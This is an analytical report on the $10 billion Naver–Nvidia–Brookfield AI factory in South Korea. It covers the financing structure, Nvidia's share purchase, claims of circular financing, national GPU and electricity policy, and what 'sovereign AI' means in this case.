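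The agreements with Nvidia and Brookfield should help Naver obtain chips during a shortage. Naver expects a stable supply, but the published terms don't guarantee it priority over Nvidia's other customers. But as a shareholder in Naver, Nvidia has a reason to treat it well.

Relying on one supplier has risks too. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, led the company's cooperation with Naver. A controversy around him in November did not threaten the immediate supply of GPUs, but it made the longer-term partnership less certain, according to 유 (2026) in *네이버, 1.3조 투자 확보에도···'엔비디아 동맹'에 드리운 그림자*. Huang resigned and then returned within days, according to The New Indian Express' *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026).

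### Which of Naver's AI plans will use the factory?

In July the companies announced several AI projects alongside the factory. NVIDIA said the new infrastructure builds on this joint work, but that statement doesn't commit the companies to running the projects there.

**HyperCLOVA X** is Naver's family of AI models. Naver is basing new versions on Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from Nvidia, and adding its own data and training. Starting from an existing model is much cheaper than training one from scratch. Naver is also the first Korean company to join Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, and will help develop the open models themselves. People disagree about whether a model built on Nvidia's work counts as sovereign.

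**The AI agent app** is meant to carry out tasks for people as well as answer their questions. Naver wants it to lead users to purchases and visits. As of November, Naver planned to launch the app before the end of 2026. It is probably part of the agent platform described in the July release, which uses Nvidia's software for building agents.

**The Seoul World Model** uses Naver's street-view images and 3D data on the city. A world model predicts how a physical scene looks and changes, which can help developers train robots or self-driving vehicles. Naver is building the Seoul model on Cosmos, Nvidia's set of world models.

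Naver already earns revenue in **the Middle East**, where it is making a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of a place, for Saudi Arabia. 정 reported that this project contributed to a 15.9% rise in sales at the division that includes cloud services and online comics. Naver also wants to sell AI infrastructure in the Middle East, Europe and the Asia-Pacific.

The factory opens in 2027, so an app released in 2026 has to start on GPUs that Naver already has.

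| Activity | Equipment it will probably use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for outside customers | Asset Co's GPUs | This is the purpose of the Brookfield contract |
| AI agent app | Naver's own GPUs, at least at first | It is due before the factory opens |
| HyperCLOVA X | Mainly Naver's own GPUs | Naver is still buying equipment for internal use |
| Seoul World Model | Naver's own GPUs for now | Development began before the factory opened |
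| Data centres in the Middle East | New equipment, paid for separately | Brookfield's $9 billion covers only the first 200 MW |

Naver could later move some of its own work to Asset Co's GPUs, which would help if customers were scarce. But Naver Cloud might still owe the usage fee and would have no payments from outside customers to cover it.

### Nvidia's chip sales

Nvidia's most obvious gain is selling up to about $9 billion of equipment. It will sell less if Asset Co does not spend the full sum or if part of it goes to builders and other suppliers.

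Even the full $9 billion is small for Nvidia. Its revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter it reported in August, according to *黄仁勋再斥“循环融资”质疑* (卞, 2026). At that rate, Nvidia takes in $9 billion in about nine days, and the $1 billion it invested in Naver is less than one day's revenue.

The longer-term gain may be worth more to Nvidia. Naver is adopting Nvidia's data centre design, GPU management software, open models and tools for building agents. Each makes it harder for Naver to change suppliers, because it would have to replace or adapt the software along with the chips.

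The factory could also bring Nvidia new users. Brookfield's version of the July press release includes a plan to reserve some of the computing power for emerging AI companies, but doesn't give an amount or a price. Start-ups that write their software for Nvidia's chips are likely to want more of those chips as they grow.

In July Naver Cloud and Nvidia were also discussing an "AI Compute Partnership" that would make Nvidia a joint partner in the business. Lee reported that the talks covered demand and capital as well as technology. Depending on its terms, the partnership could make Nvidia responsible for finding customers or sharing losses. Naver does not appear to have announced a final agreement.

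### Nvidia's shares in Naver

Nvidia paid for its Naver shares on 6 November, after the Brookfield contract met the condition of at least $9 billion in other financing. The final terms differ from those announced in July, which many articles still use.

| | July plan | Final terms |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's payment | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Value in won | 1.4809 trillion | 1.3412 trillion |
| New shares | 7,241,564 | 6,558,435 |
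| Price per share in won | 204,500 | 204,500 |
| Price per share in dollars | About $138 | About $152 |
| Nvidia's stake | About 4.54% | About 4.13% |

The companies had fixed the share price in won and Nvidia's payment in dollars, so when the dollar fell against the won, the payment bought about 680,000 fewer shares.

Nvidia is now Naver's third-largest shareholder. 정 listed the two larger shareholders as South Korea's National Pension Service, with 9.49% in August, and the asset manager BlackRock, with 7.09%. The new shares reduce the stake of Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, from 4.03% to about 3.8%, making him the fourth-largest shareholder. Asked about a similar loss of ownership in another deal in November 2025, Lee said that the business mattered more than his stake.

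A 4.13% stake gives Nvidia some influence but no control. Nvidia can't sell the new shares for a year, according to EconoTimes' *Naver Sets Nov. 3 Share Count for Nvidia's Planned $1 Billion Investment* (2026). By about November 2027, when it can sell, the first stage of the factory should have been running for several months.

Nvidia will profit from its Naver shares if Naver's business grows, and lose money if it does badly. CNA's *South Korea's Naver jumps 10% on Nvidia's US$1 billion investment plan* (2026) reported that Naver's share price rose more than 10% on 27 July, the first trading day after the announcement. By October the shares had lost most of their gains since the project was announced in June.

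The share issue was Naver's first to a chosen investor in 22 years.

#### Why Naver cancelled some of its own shares

Issuing new shares leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. To limit concern about this, Naver's board decided in July to cancel 4.9 million treasury shares, which are Naver shares that the company itself holds. The shares, worth about 1 trillion won, were to be cancelled on 3 August.

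Other shareholders' portion of Naver's votes and dividends falls by roughly 4%, although both changes together raise the total number of shares by only about 1.7 million, or 1%. Treasury shares carry no votes and receive no dividends, so cancelling them reduces the share count without offsetting this dilution.

The cancellation protects shareholders from later dilution because Naver can no longer sell those 4.9 million shares or use them to pay for an acquisition. It used none of Nvidia's money, since Naver already held the shares.

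### Brookfield's return and its reasons for investing

Naver's guarantee of the usage fees makes this investment safer for Brookfield than buying GPUs and looking for customers itself.

Borrowing could greatly increase Brookfield's return. In the earlier example, banks lent Asset Co $8 billion at a hypothetical 7% and Brookfield's fund supplied the other $1 billion. The table shows what the fund would earn from the fees Naver expects.

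| Part of the fees that pays for maintenance, buildings or other services | Fund's yearly return |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| A tenth | 38% |
| A fifth | 7% |

The first figure is implausibly high, so the fees probably pay for more than the loan and Brookfield's profit. The range also shows how sensitive the fund's return would be to small changes in costs or fees. Lenders are paid first, so a modest shortfall could remove most of the fund's profit.

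Most of the profit would go to the fund's investors. Brookfield, as the fund's manager, normally earns a fee from them and may also take a share of the profit.

#### The $100 billion programme

Brookfield's partners in its AI infrastructure programme of up to $100 billion are Nvidia and the Kuwait Investment Authority, which invests Kuwait's state wealth. The $9 billion for Naver would be 9% of that total if all of it counts toward the programme.

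Brookfield also says it already manages about $100 billion of AI-related assets, including data centres, computing equipment, chip manufacturing and power plants. This figure is separate from the programme's $100 billion, which is the most Brookfield hopes to invest.

The Naver deal also helps Brookfield expand in South Korea. Adding $9 billion of equipment would increase its $12 billion of assets there by three quarters. Han (2026), in *'Naver and NVIDIA Form $10 Billion AI Alliance'*, reported Brookfield's view that South Korea has everything it needs to become a leader in AI, and that building national AI infrastructure is essential to becoming one.

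#### Why Naver chose Brookfield

Several large investment firms were interested in the project. Han wrote that Naver gave Brookfield the exclusive right to negotiate mainly because it could supply physical assets such as data centres and power.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with Naver's statement in August that it already had enough land and power. For the first 200 MW, Brookfield's most important contribution is probably money. Its experience with power and construction could matter more if Naver expands towards 1 GW.

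Brookfield's promise to help find customers could also be useful, because the firm operates in more than 30 countries and could introduce Naver to companies it already works with.

Brookfield has a reason to keep this promise because the usage fee is linked to revenue, so Asset Co should earn more when customers pay more. The incentive would be weaker if a high minimum fee already gave Brookfield most of the return it wanted.

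### Is the financing circular?

In circular financing, a supplier gives money to a customer, who uses some of it to buy the supplier's products. Critics say Nvidia does this on a large scale by investing in AI companies and backing data-centre projects that then buy its chips.

Asset Co will buy Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has two links to the money in the deal. It bought shares in Naver, and it is a founding partner of the Brookfield programme whose fund is setting up Asset Co.

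The arrangement can make a supplier's sales look stronger than they are. If Naver spent the whole $1 billion on Nvidia equipment, Nvidia would record $1 billion of revenue and own $1 billion of shares, but its cash would be unchanged except for the cost of making the equipment. In effect, Naver would have paid with its own shares.

#### How much of the purchase could Nvidia's money fund?

The money moves in these steps:

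1. Nvidia pays Naver $1 billion for shares. This money goes to Naver and not to Asset Co.
2. Nvidia may also have put money into Brookfield's fund. The July release calls Nvidia a founding partner but gives no amount.
3. Brookfield's fund and the banks provide Asset Co with up to $9 billion.
4. Asset Co buys GPUs from Nvidia and other infrastructure from other suppliers.
5. Naver spends the $1 billion from Nvidia on the AI factory, and some of this may go back to Nvidia too.

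The table shows how much of the $10 billion could originally have come from Nvidia, assuming Nvidia receives all of it as payment for equipment. The percentages in the first column are invented because Nvidia's contribution to the fund is not public.

| Nvidia's part of Brookfield's fund | If the fund provides $1 billion and banks lend $8 billion | If the fund provides all $9 billion |
|---|---|---|
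| None | $1 billion, or 10% | $1 billion, or 10% |
| A tenth | $1.1 billion, or 11% | $1.9 billion, or 19% |
| A quarter | $1.25 billion, or 12.5% | $3.25 billion, or 32.5% |

The column with the bank loan is probably more accurate, because KB Kookmin Bank will reportedly lead an $8 billion loan. In that column, Nvidia provides about a tenth of the money.

The real proportion could be lower or somewhat higher. If Naver spent its $1 billion on buildings and power, only Nvidia's part of the fund would return to Nvidia. If Asset Co spent a third of its $9 billion with other suppliers and Naver spent its whole $1 billion with Nvidia, the money Nvidia gave Naver would pay for a seventh of Nvidia's sales to the project.

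Nvidia is therefore unlikely to be paying for most of its own sales here. Its condition for investing supports this, since Naver first had to find nine times as much money elsewhere. The condition also helped to ensure that the buyer could afford the chips.

#### The case against Nvidia

Nvidia may contribute more than money, because investors can treat its involvement as a sign that a project is sound. In July, the Korean news site Newsway reported a view that Nvidia would act as an "anchor investor" and help Naver attract the rest of the money for 1 GW of capacity, which could cost up to 90 trillion won.

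Nvidia's interest in selling chips becomes a problem if other investors rely on its judgement. Nvidia earns money from the equipment even if the factory later struggles to find customers, although it would then lose some of its investment in Naver. It therefore has less reason to be careful than a lender with nothing to sell.

The larger concern is the number of such deals. Nvidia has promised $105 billion of support for a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use, and is working with financial companies to arrange up to $500 billion for other projects, according to 卞. Critics fear that part of the demand for Nvidia's chips does not come from real business, and that debts would go bad one after another if AI companies earned less than expected.

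Critics compare Nvidia's financing of its customers with the internet bubble of the late 1990s, when makers of telecoms equipment lent customers the money to buy it. Many of those customers failed, and the manufacturers lost both the loans and future sales. Foroohar (2026) raised the criticism again in November in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, a commentary on what would happen if that financing collapsed.

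South Korean critics of the deal, such as 정, have been more concerned that Naver bears the risk. The guarantee Naver gave in October strengthens this argument. It also distinguishes the deal from those in which Nvidia supports a weak customer, because here Naver supports the payments.

#### Nvidia's defence

Huang rejected the criticism in August, 卞 reported. He argued that AI companies are the first start-ups to need tens of billions of dollars, and that even the best of them lack the credit rating and financial history to borrow cheaply. Nvidia has both, so it can help them. It also wants to own part of companies it expects to be very successful.

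This does not explain the investment in Naver very well, because Naver is profitable, has an AA+ credit rating in South Korea and could have borrowed $1 billion. A better explanation is that both companies wanted a closer partnership, and that selling shares let Naver raise money without adding to its debt.

Huang also argues that the risk is low because computing equipment can be moved to another customer or another type of work. That applies to Naver if one customer fails while demand is strong, because the B300s and Vera Rubin chips are standard products that many companies could use.

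It helps much less if demand falls everywhere, since Naver would be looking for new customers when every other GPU cloud was too. Naver would have to pay whatever the contract required, while Nvidia's direct loss on this project would still be limited to its Naver shares and anything it has in Brookfield's fund, unless it has made undisclosed commitments.

Where the final customers get their money matters most. If they pay for the computing power out of what they earn from users, the chips meet a real need, even if Nvidia helped to finance them. Part of the demand could disappear, though, if customers rely on money from investors such as Nvidia and that investment stops. Nvidia has stakes in many AI companies, and outsiders can't tell whether Naver's anonymous first customer is one of them.

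## How does the deal fit South Korea's AI plans?

South Korea's government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, repeated that goal in an October 2025 press release from NVIDIA (2025), which announced a plan to bring more than 260,000 Nvidia GPUs to the country. Naver's contract with Brookfield is a private deal, but the companies have promoted the AI factory as part of the national effort.

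### Public GPUs and a state fund

The science ministry plans to install up to 50,000 Nvidia GPUs over several years for Korean companies, start-ups and researchers. Naver Cloud and two other Korean cloud providers, NHN Cloud and Kakao, were to install the first 13,000.

Some of the rest will go to the National AI Computing Center in Haenam, a county in the far south-west, where construction started on 3 August 2026. The ministry aims to have 15,000 advanced AI chips there by 2028 and offer them to companies, universities and research institutes at reasonable prices, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽…2028년 GPU 1만5000장 구축*. The centre will also include an area for Korean chip designers to test their products.

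*'AI 고속도로' 깐다…삼성SDS 주도 국가AI컴퓨팅센터 착공* (박, 2026) puts the cost of the National AI Computing Center at 2.5 trillion won, or about $1.9 billion at the October exchange rate. That is roughly $126,000 per chip including the building, so the estimate of $100,000 per GPU for Naver's factory is plausible.

Naver Cloud also belongs to the consortium for this project, which is led by the IT services company Samsung SDS and won the contract as the only bidder, according to *해남서 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공⋯AI고속도로 구축 본격화* (안, 2026). In June, the consortium, the government and the state-backed National Growth Fund set up a joint company to build and run the centre.

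The National Growth Fund lends to and invests in advanced industries. In July the government raised the fund's planned size from 150 trillion to 200 trillion won over five years, according to *국민성장펀드 200조로 늘려 매년 10조씩 더…우주항공 등도 지원* (강, 2026). Its AI investments include Upstage, which develops models, and the chip designers Rebellions and FuriosaAI. *국민성장펀드가 찍은 AI 3총사···'서비스' 아닌 '인프라'에 베팅* (유, 2026) notes that all three make the technology that AI services run on, not the services themselves.

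On 26 November the fund approved money for a project that closely resembles Naver's. Hyundai Motor Group has set up an SPV that will buy about 20,000 GPUs and rent them to Hyundai, Kia and other companies in the group. 도 (2026), in *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인*, gave the sources of the 2.2 trillion won:

| Source | Shares | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| State fund | 216 billion won | 1 trillion won |
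| Hyundai companies | 224.8 billion won | None |
| Private lenders | None | 763.3 billion won |

The state fund provides 55% of the money and gets 49% of the shares. In Naver's deal, by contrast, a foreign investor owns the SPV, and most of the computing power is for customers outside the group.

### Are Naver's 100,000 GPUs additional?

In the October 2025 plan, the science ministry, Samsung Electronics, SK Group and Hyundai Motor Group would each have about 50,000 GPUs. Naver Cloud had the largest share, with more than 60,000 for sovereign AI and for physical AI, which controls machines such as robots and vehicles.

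Neither Naver nor Nvidia appears to have said whether the AI factory's roughly 100,000 GPUs include those 60,000. Nvidia's July blog post compared the 200 MW factory only with the 55 MW version announced in June.

Most of the 100,000 GPUs are probably additional to those in the October plan. That plan was for Blackwell GPUs, including the RTX PRO 6000, whereas the AI factory will probably use mostly Vera Rubin. The factory's GPUs are also meant for outside customers, while Naver is still buying others for its own services.

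Some overlap is possible, though, because the factory will contain some Blackwell chips and Nvidia gave no deadline for the 60,000. Naver's budget is another reason for doubt, since 60,000 GPUs at the AI factory's average cost would come to $6 billion, about eight times what Naver expected in late 2025 to spend on GPUs for new businesses. Naver could reach 60,000 by buying many RTX PRO 6000 cards, which cost far less than the AI factory's chips. It could also count some of Asset Co's GPUs towards the total.

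The two plans therefore total between 100,000 and 160,000 GPUs, probably closer to 160,000 if Naver carries out both in full. Together with the national 260,000, the 100,000 would bring the country's gain from the two announcements to at most 360,000, which is an upper limit rather than a count of installed chips.

### The San Francisco summit

Naver, Nvidia and Brookfield announced the 200 MW plan during President Lee Jae Myung's AI summit in San Francisco on 24 July 2026. At the summit, Lee presented a "San Francisco AI Declaration" that called for large investments in AI chips, data centres and physical AI. He shared the stage with the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip company Broadcom, as well as the leaders of Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver.

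The president also posed with Jensen Huang and Naver's chairman after their companies signed the agreement for Nvidia's investment. This gave the project political backing, but the companies were to provide the money.

SK Group, whose businesses include the memory-chip maker SK hynix and the mobile operator SK Telecom, announced a much larger plan than Naver's that day, a partnership with Nvidia worth more than $500 billion. That is more than 50 times the $10 billion for Naver's factory. At Naver's estimated cost of $50 million per MW, $500 billion would pay for about 10 GW of AI data centres.

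The SK figure is much less firm. NVIDIA described it as a plan to build infrastructure for worldwide demand, using Vera Rubin systems with SK hynix memory, but did not give a timetable, divide the sum between data centres and chips, or specify how much SK would spend in South Korea. Naver now has a signed contract, a first customer and an opening date.

| Project | Announced size | Main users | Position by early December 2026 |
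|---|---|---|---|
| SK Group and Nvidia | More than $500 billion | Customers worldwide | Plan announced in July |
| Naver AI factory | $10 billion, about 100,000 GPUs | Outside customers | Contract signed, first stage due in early 2027 |
| National AI Computing Center | $1.9 billion, 15,000 chips | Korean companies and researchers | Under construction |
| Hyundai's GPU company | $1.7 billion, about 20,000 GPUs | Hyundai group | State funding approved |

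Of the three projects with a specific site and budget, Naver's is by far the largest. By Nvidia's count, it would have twice as many GPUs as the government plans to install for the whole country.

### Does Naver's project receive public support?

The largest known item is April's 400 billion won loan for GAK Sejong, which equals about 3% of the AI factory's $10 billion.

The National Growth Fund is also helping Naver, though only indirectly, by supporting a wind farm in Yeongyang, in the south-east, that supplies electricity to Naver's data centre. The fund split 160 billion won among the wind farm, an undersea cable factory and a chip-parts factory, according to 이데일리's *국민성장펀드, 네이버 풍력·LS전선·심텍에 1600억 지원* (2026).

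Neither sum is part of the Brookfield contract. No tax relief or special permits appear to have been announced for the AI factory, although Naver or Asset Co might qualify for tax credits open to any company. State-owned banks could also be among the unnamed lenders behind the project's $8 billion loan.

The state fund will provide Hyundai's project with about three times the amount of Naver's April loan, although the project's budget is only a sixth of Naver's. This doesn't necessarily mean that the government prefers Hyundai, because Naver had already found a foreign investor willing to buy the GPUs and may not have asked for more state money.

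Korean private lenders were cautious before the contract. In October Choi quoted someone involved in project financing as saying that lenders could not move quickly while there were doubts about real demand for AI data centres. The report that KB Kookmin would lead the loan came less than a month later, after Naver had given its guarantee but before it had announced a customer, so the guarantee may have persuaded the lenders.

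### Electricity and data-centre rules

Many companies want to build AI data centres in South Korea, but the electricity grid cannot connect them all quickly. Large users must first pass a power-impact assessment, in which the authorities examine how a new site would affect the local grid. Data centres accounted for 93% of the volume applied for, according to *AIDC '알박기' 막아야”…전력계통평가 신청 물량 93%가 데이터센터* (최, 2026).

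Some of those data centres may never be built. 최 found that the draft rules would not stop companies from getting permission for a good site and leaving it unused. Such speculation makes demand look larger than it is and can keep out companies that are ready to build. It also makes sites that already have power, such as GAK Sejong, more valuable.

The government is using the assessment to move data centres away from the Seoul area. It is raising the pass mark there from 70 to 75 points, including for projects already awaiting a result. The industry objected that setting a higher mark for data centres alone was unfair, as 이 (2026) reported in *데이터센터 수도권 진입장벽 더 높인다*.

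Outside the Seoul area the rules are becoming easier. A special law on AI data centres, which the main parties agreed on, takes effect in March 2027. On 20 November the science ministry published draft rules for applying it, which 강 (2026) described in *비수도권 AIDC 50㎿ 이하 전평 면제…인정 기준도 구체화*:

- **Small sites.** AI data centres outside the Seoul area need no power-impact assessment if they contract for 50 MW or less. The government considered a limit of 100 MW but was concerned about the effect on local grids.
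- **Special zones.** Data centres of any size in these zones would need only the technical part of the assessment.
- **Fast track.** Projects that the government has designated as national "mega-projects", or that apply for all their permits together, would move up the queue.
- **Definition.** To qualify, a site needs a minimum number of AI chips and the equipment to run them. Its total power must be no more than 1.5 times what its computing equipment uses, which limits the power for cooling and other purposes.

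These rules could still change, and they will come too late to make much difference to Naver's first 55 MW, which is due to open in the first half of 2027 at a site that already has power.

Later stages could benefit. GAK Sejong is outside the Seoul area, but raising its supply from 135 to 270 MW would add far more than 50 MW, so the expansion would probably need an assessment unless Naver already has permission. A special zone or the fast track could shorten that assessment. The roughly 110 MW that Naver may need elsewhere could fit into three buildings of under 50 MW each. If those buildings are outside the Seoul area, they could be exempt even if their owners have to convert them for AI. Naver has not named the buildings, so outsiders can't check which rules apply.

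Data centers exempted from the assessment still need electricity and power lines. In August parliament passed three laws that let private companies build transmission lines, which only the state-controlled utility KEPCO could do before, according to *앞으로 민간기업도 송전망 건설한다…‘3대 메가’ 전력수요 대응* (김, 2026). New lines usually take years, so the change matters more for Naver's 1 GW ambition than for the 200 MW it wants by 2028.

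Electricity pricing is also unsettled. In October a lawmaker from the ruling Democratic Party criticised the government for promoting AI data centres without proper rules on their initial electricity charges or on connecting them to the grid, as 김 (2026) reported in *[2026 국감] AI 데이터센터 늘린다더니…전기요금·전력망 기준 정비 시급*. Initial charges matter to a data centre that fills up gradually, because it may reserve much more power than it uses in its first years.

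### Is the AI factory "sovereign"?

In the July announcement, Brookfield and its partners called their long-term goal "gigawatt-scale sovereign AI infrastructure". *Naver, NVIDIA, and Brookfield to Invest $10 Billion in South Korea’s AI* (Kim, 2026) quotes both Huang and Naver's chairman using the word "sovereign". It can mean that a country controls its AI, or merely that it has AI it can rely on. The National AI Computing Center is a useful comparison because the state partly owns it.

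| | Naver AI factory | National AI Computing Center |
|---|---|---|
| Location | GAK Sejong at first, and leased sites that Naver has not named | Haenam |
| Operator | Naver Cloud | Korean public-private company |
| Owner of the equipment | Asset Co, which belongs to Brookfield's side | Probably the same public-private company |
| Chip supplier | Nvidia | Nvidia, with support for Korean chips |
| Models | Customers choose; Naver is basing HyperCLOVA X on Nvidia's Nemotron | Users choose |
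| Who gets the capacity | One US company so far | Korean companies, researchers and government |

The factory's location and operator are the strongest grounds for calling it sovereign. Korean law applies to equipment in Sejong, and Naver Cloud's own staff can keep it running. Data that must stay in South Korea can stay there. The claim would be weaker for any capacity added abroad later.

Brookfield's ownership probably matters little from day to day, because Naver Cloud has the right to use the GPUs as long as it pays. It could matter in a dispute or after the six years of payments end, when Asset Co might be free to sell the GPUs to a buyer in another country. Much of the money may still come from Korea. If Korean banks provide most of the $8 billion loan, they will have lent more for the equipment than Brookfield's fund has invested in it.

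The most serious dependence is on the chip supplier, Nvidia. The US government controls exports of advanced AI chips and could restrict later deliveries. Chips already in Sejong would keep working, but Naver would have trouble replacing them or adding more. The national centre and most countries' AI projects have much the same weakness. South Korea has some influence in return, because Nvidia needs memory from SK hynix.

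Basing HyperCLOVA X on Nvidia's Nemotron makes Naver less dependent on Nvidia than buying its chips does. Because Nemotron is open, Naver can keep a copy, change it and run it on its own computers. But Naver would rely on Nvidia for much of the original training, and might lose some of its ability to train a large model from scratch.

#### The government's own model project

The science ministry takes a stricter view of sovereignty for AI models. Its Sovereign AI Foundation Models project supports Korean companies that develop large general-purpose models. In October 2025 the participants were Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, the AI company of game developer NCSoft.

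Korean media reported in January 2026 that the ministry had dropped Naver Cloud after the first evaluation because its model included a pre-trained image-processing component from Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The ministry wanted the teams to train their models themselves.

By that standard, a HyperCLOVA X based on Nemotron would be even less independent, because the whole model would start from another company's work. According to Nvidia, though, the project itself was to use Nvidia's software and open training data. The ministry therefore allowed Korean teams to use foreign tools and data, but not parts of a finished foreign model.

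Naver's choice saves money even if it does not meet the ministry's standard. The government, however, supports the project to make sure some Korean companies know how to do all of the training themselves.

#### Who will get the computing power?

In July the companies said the factory would serve developers in both South Korea and the United States, The Korea Times reported. The first customer is American. In November a Naver Cloud director said the company would not limit the business to South Korea or the public sector.

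The companies do not appear to have announced a size, price or opening date for the "dedicated resource pool" that they planned in July for emerging AI companies. Even a small pool could be useful, since 1% of the factory would be 2 MW, or about 1,000 GPUs, based on Nvidia's figures.

The pool may make it hard for Naver Cloud to cover the usage fee. Start-ups tend to want smaller amounts of computing power for shorter periods, while Naver Cloud wants customers that need several megawatts or more. If Naver offered start-ups a discount, someone else would have to make up the difference. Nvidia might do so to attract new users, and the government could also pay.

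### Does it strengthen South Korea?

Brookfield calls such infrastructure essential to the country and has money at stake in saying so, but there is a reasonable case for this view even when the customers are foreign. Naver's engineers would learn to run tens of thousands of the newest GPUs, which few companies in Asia have done, and could use that experience in later Korean projects. The country also gets a large data centre for little public money. An industry source told 정 (2026), in *네이버, 엔비디아와 동맹 맺고 AI 팩토리 승부수 [종합2]* that the partnership could help make up for Naver's small size compared with the largest technology companies.

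Capacity that serves a US company today could serve Korean users later. The first contract will end in the early 2030s, and most of the planned 200 MW is still unsold. In a severe chip shortage, a Korean company would have a better chance of renting GPUs from a supplier in Sejong than from one in Texas, unless Naver had already promised them to someone else.

The financial benefit to South Korea is smaller than the deal's size suggests. Naver could spend most of what its first customer pays on usage fees, and much of that money will pay for Nvidia GPUs and returns to Brookfield's investors. South Korea keeps the interest paid to Korean banks, wages and other local spending, Naver's margin and any tax.

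The deal also has drawbacks for South Korea. The factory will use scarce grid capacity, and Naver's shareholders and possibly Korean banks will bear losses if it does not attract customers. Naver will also depend more on Nvidia. The spending does little for Rebellions and FuriosaAI, which the state is funding so that the country has its own chips.

On balance, the project strengthens South Korea's position as a place to build and run AI data centres more than its control over AI. The government could increase that control without owning the factory, for example by reserving some of the unsold capacity for Korean researchers and start-ups. It would have to pay for that capacity, but would probably get a better price while Naver is still looking for customers.
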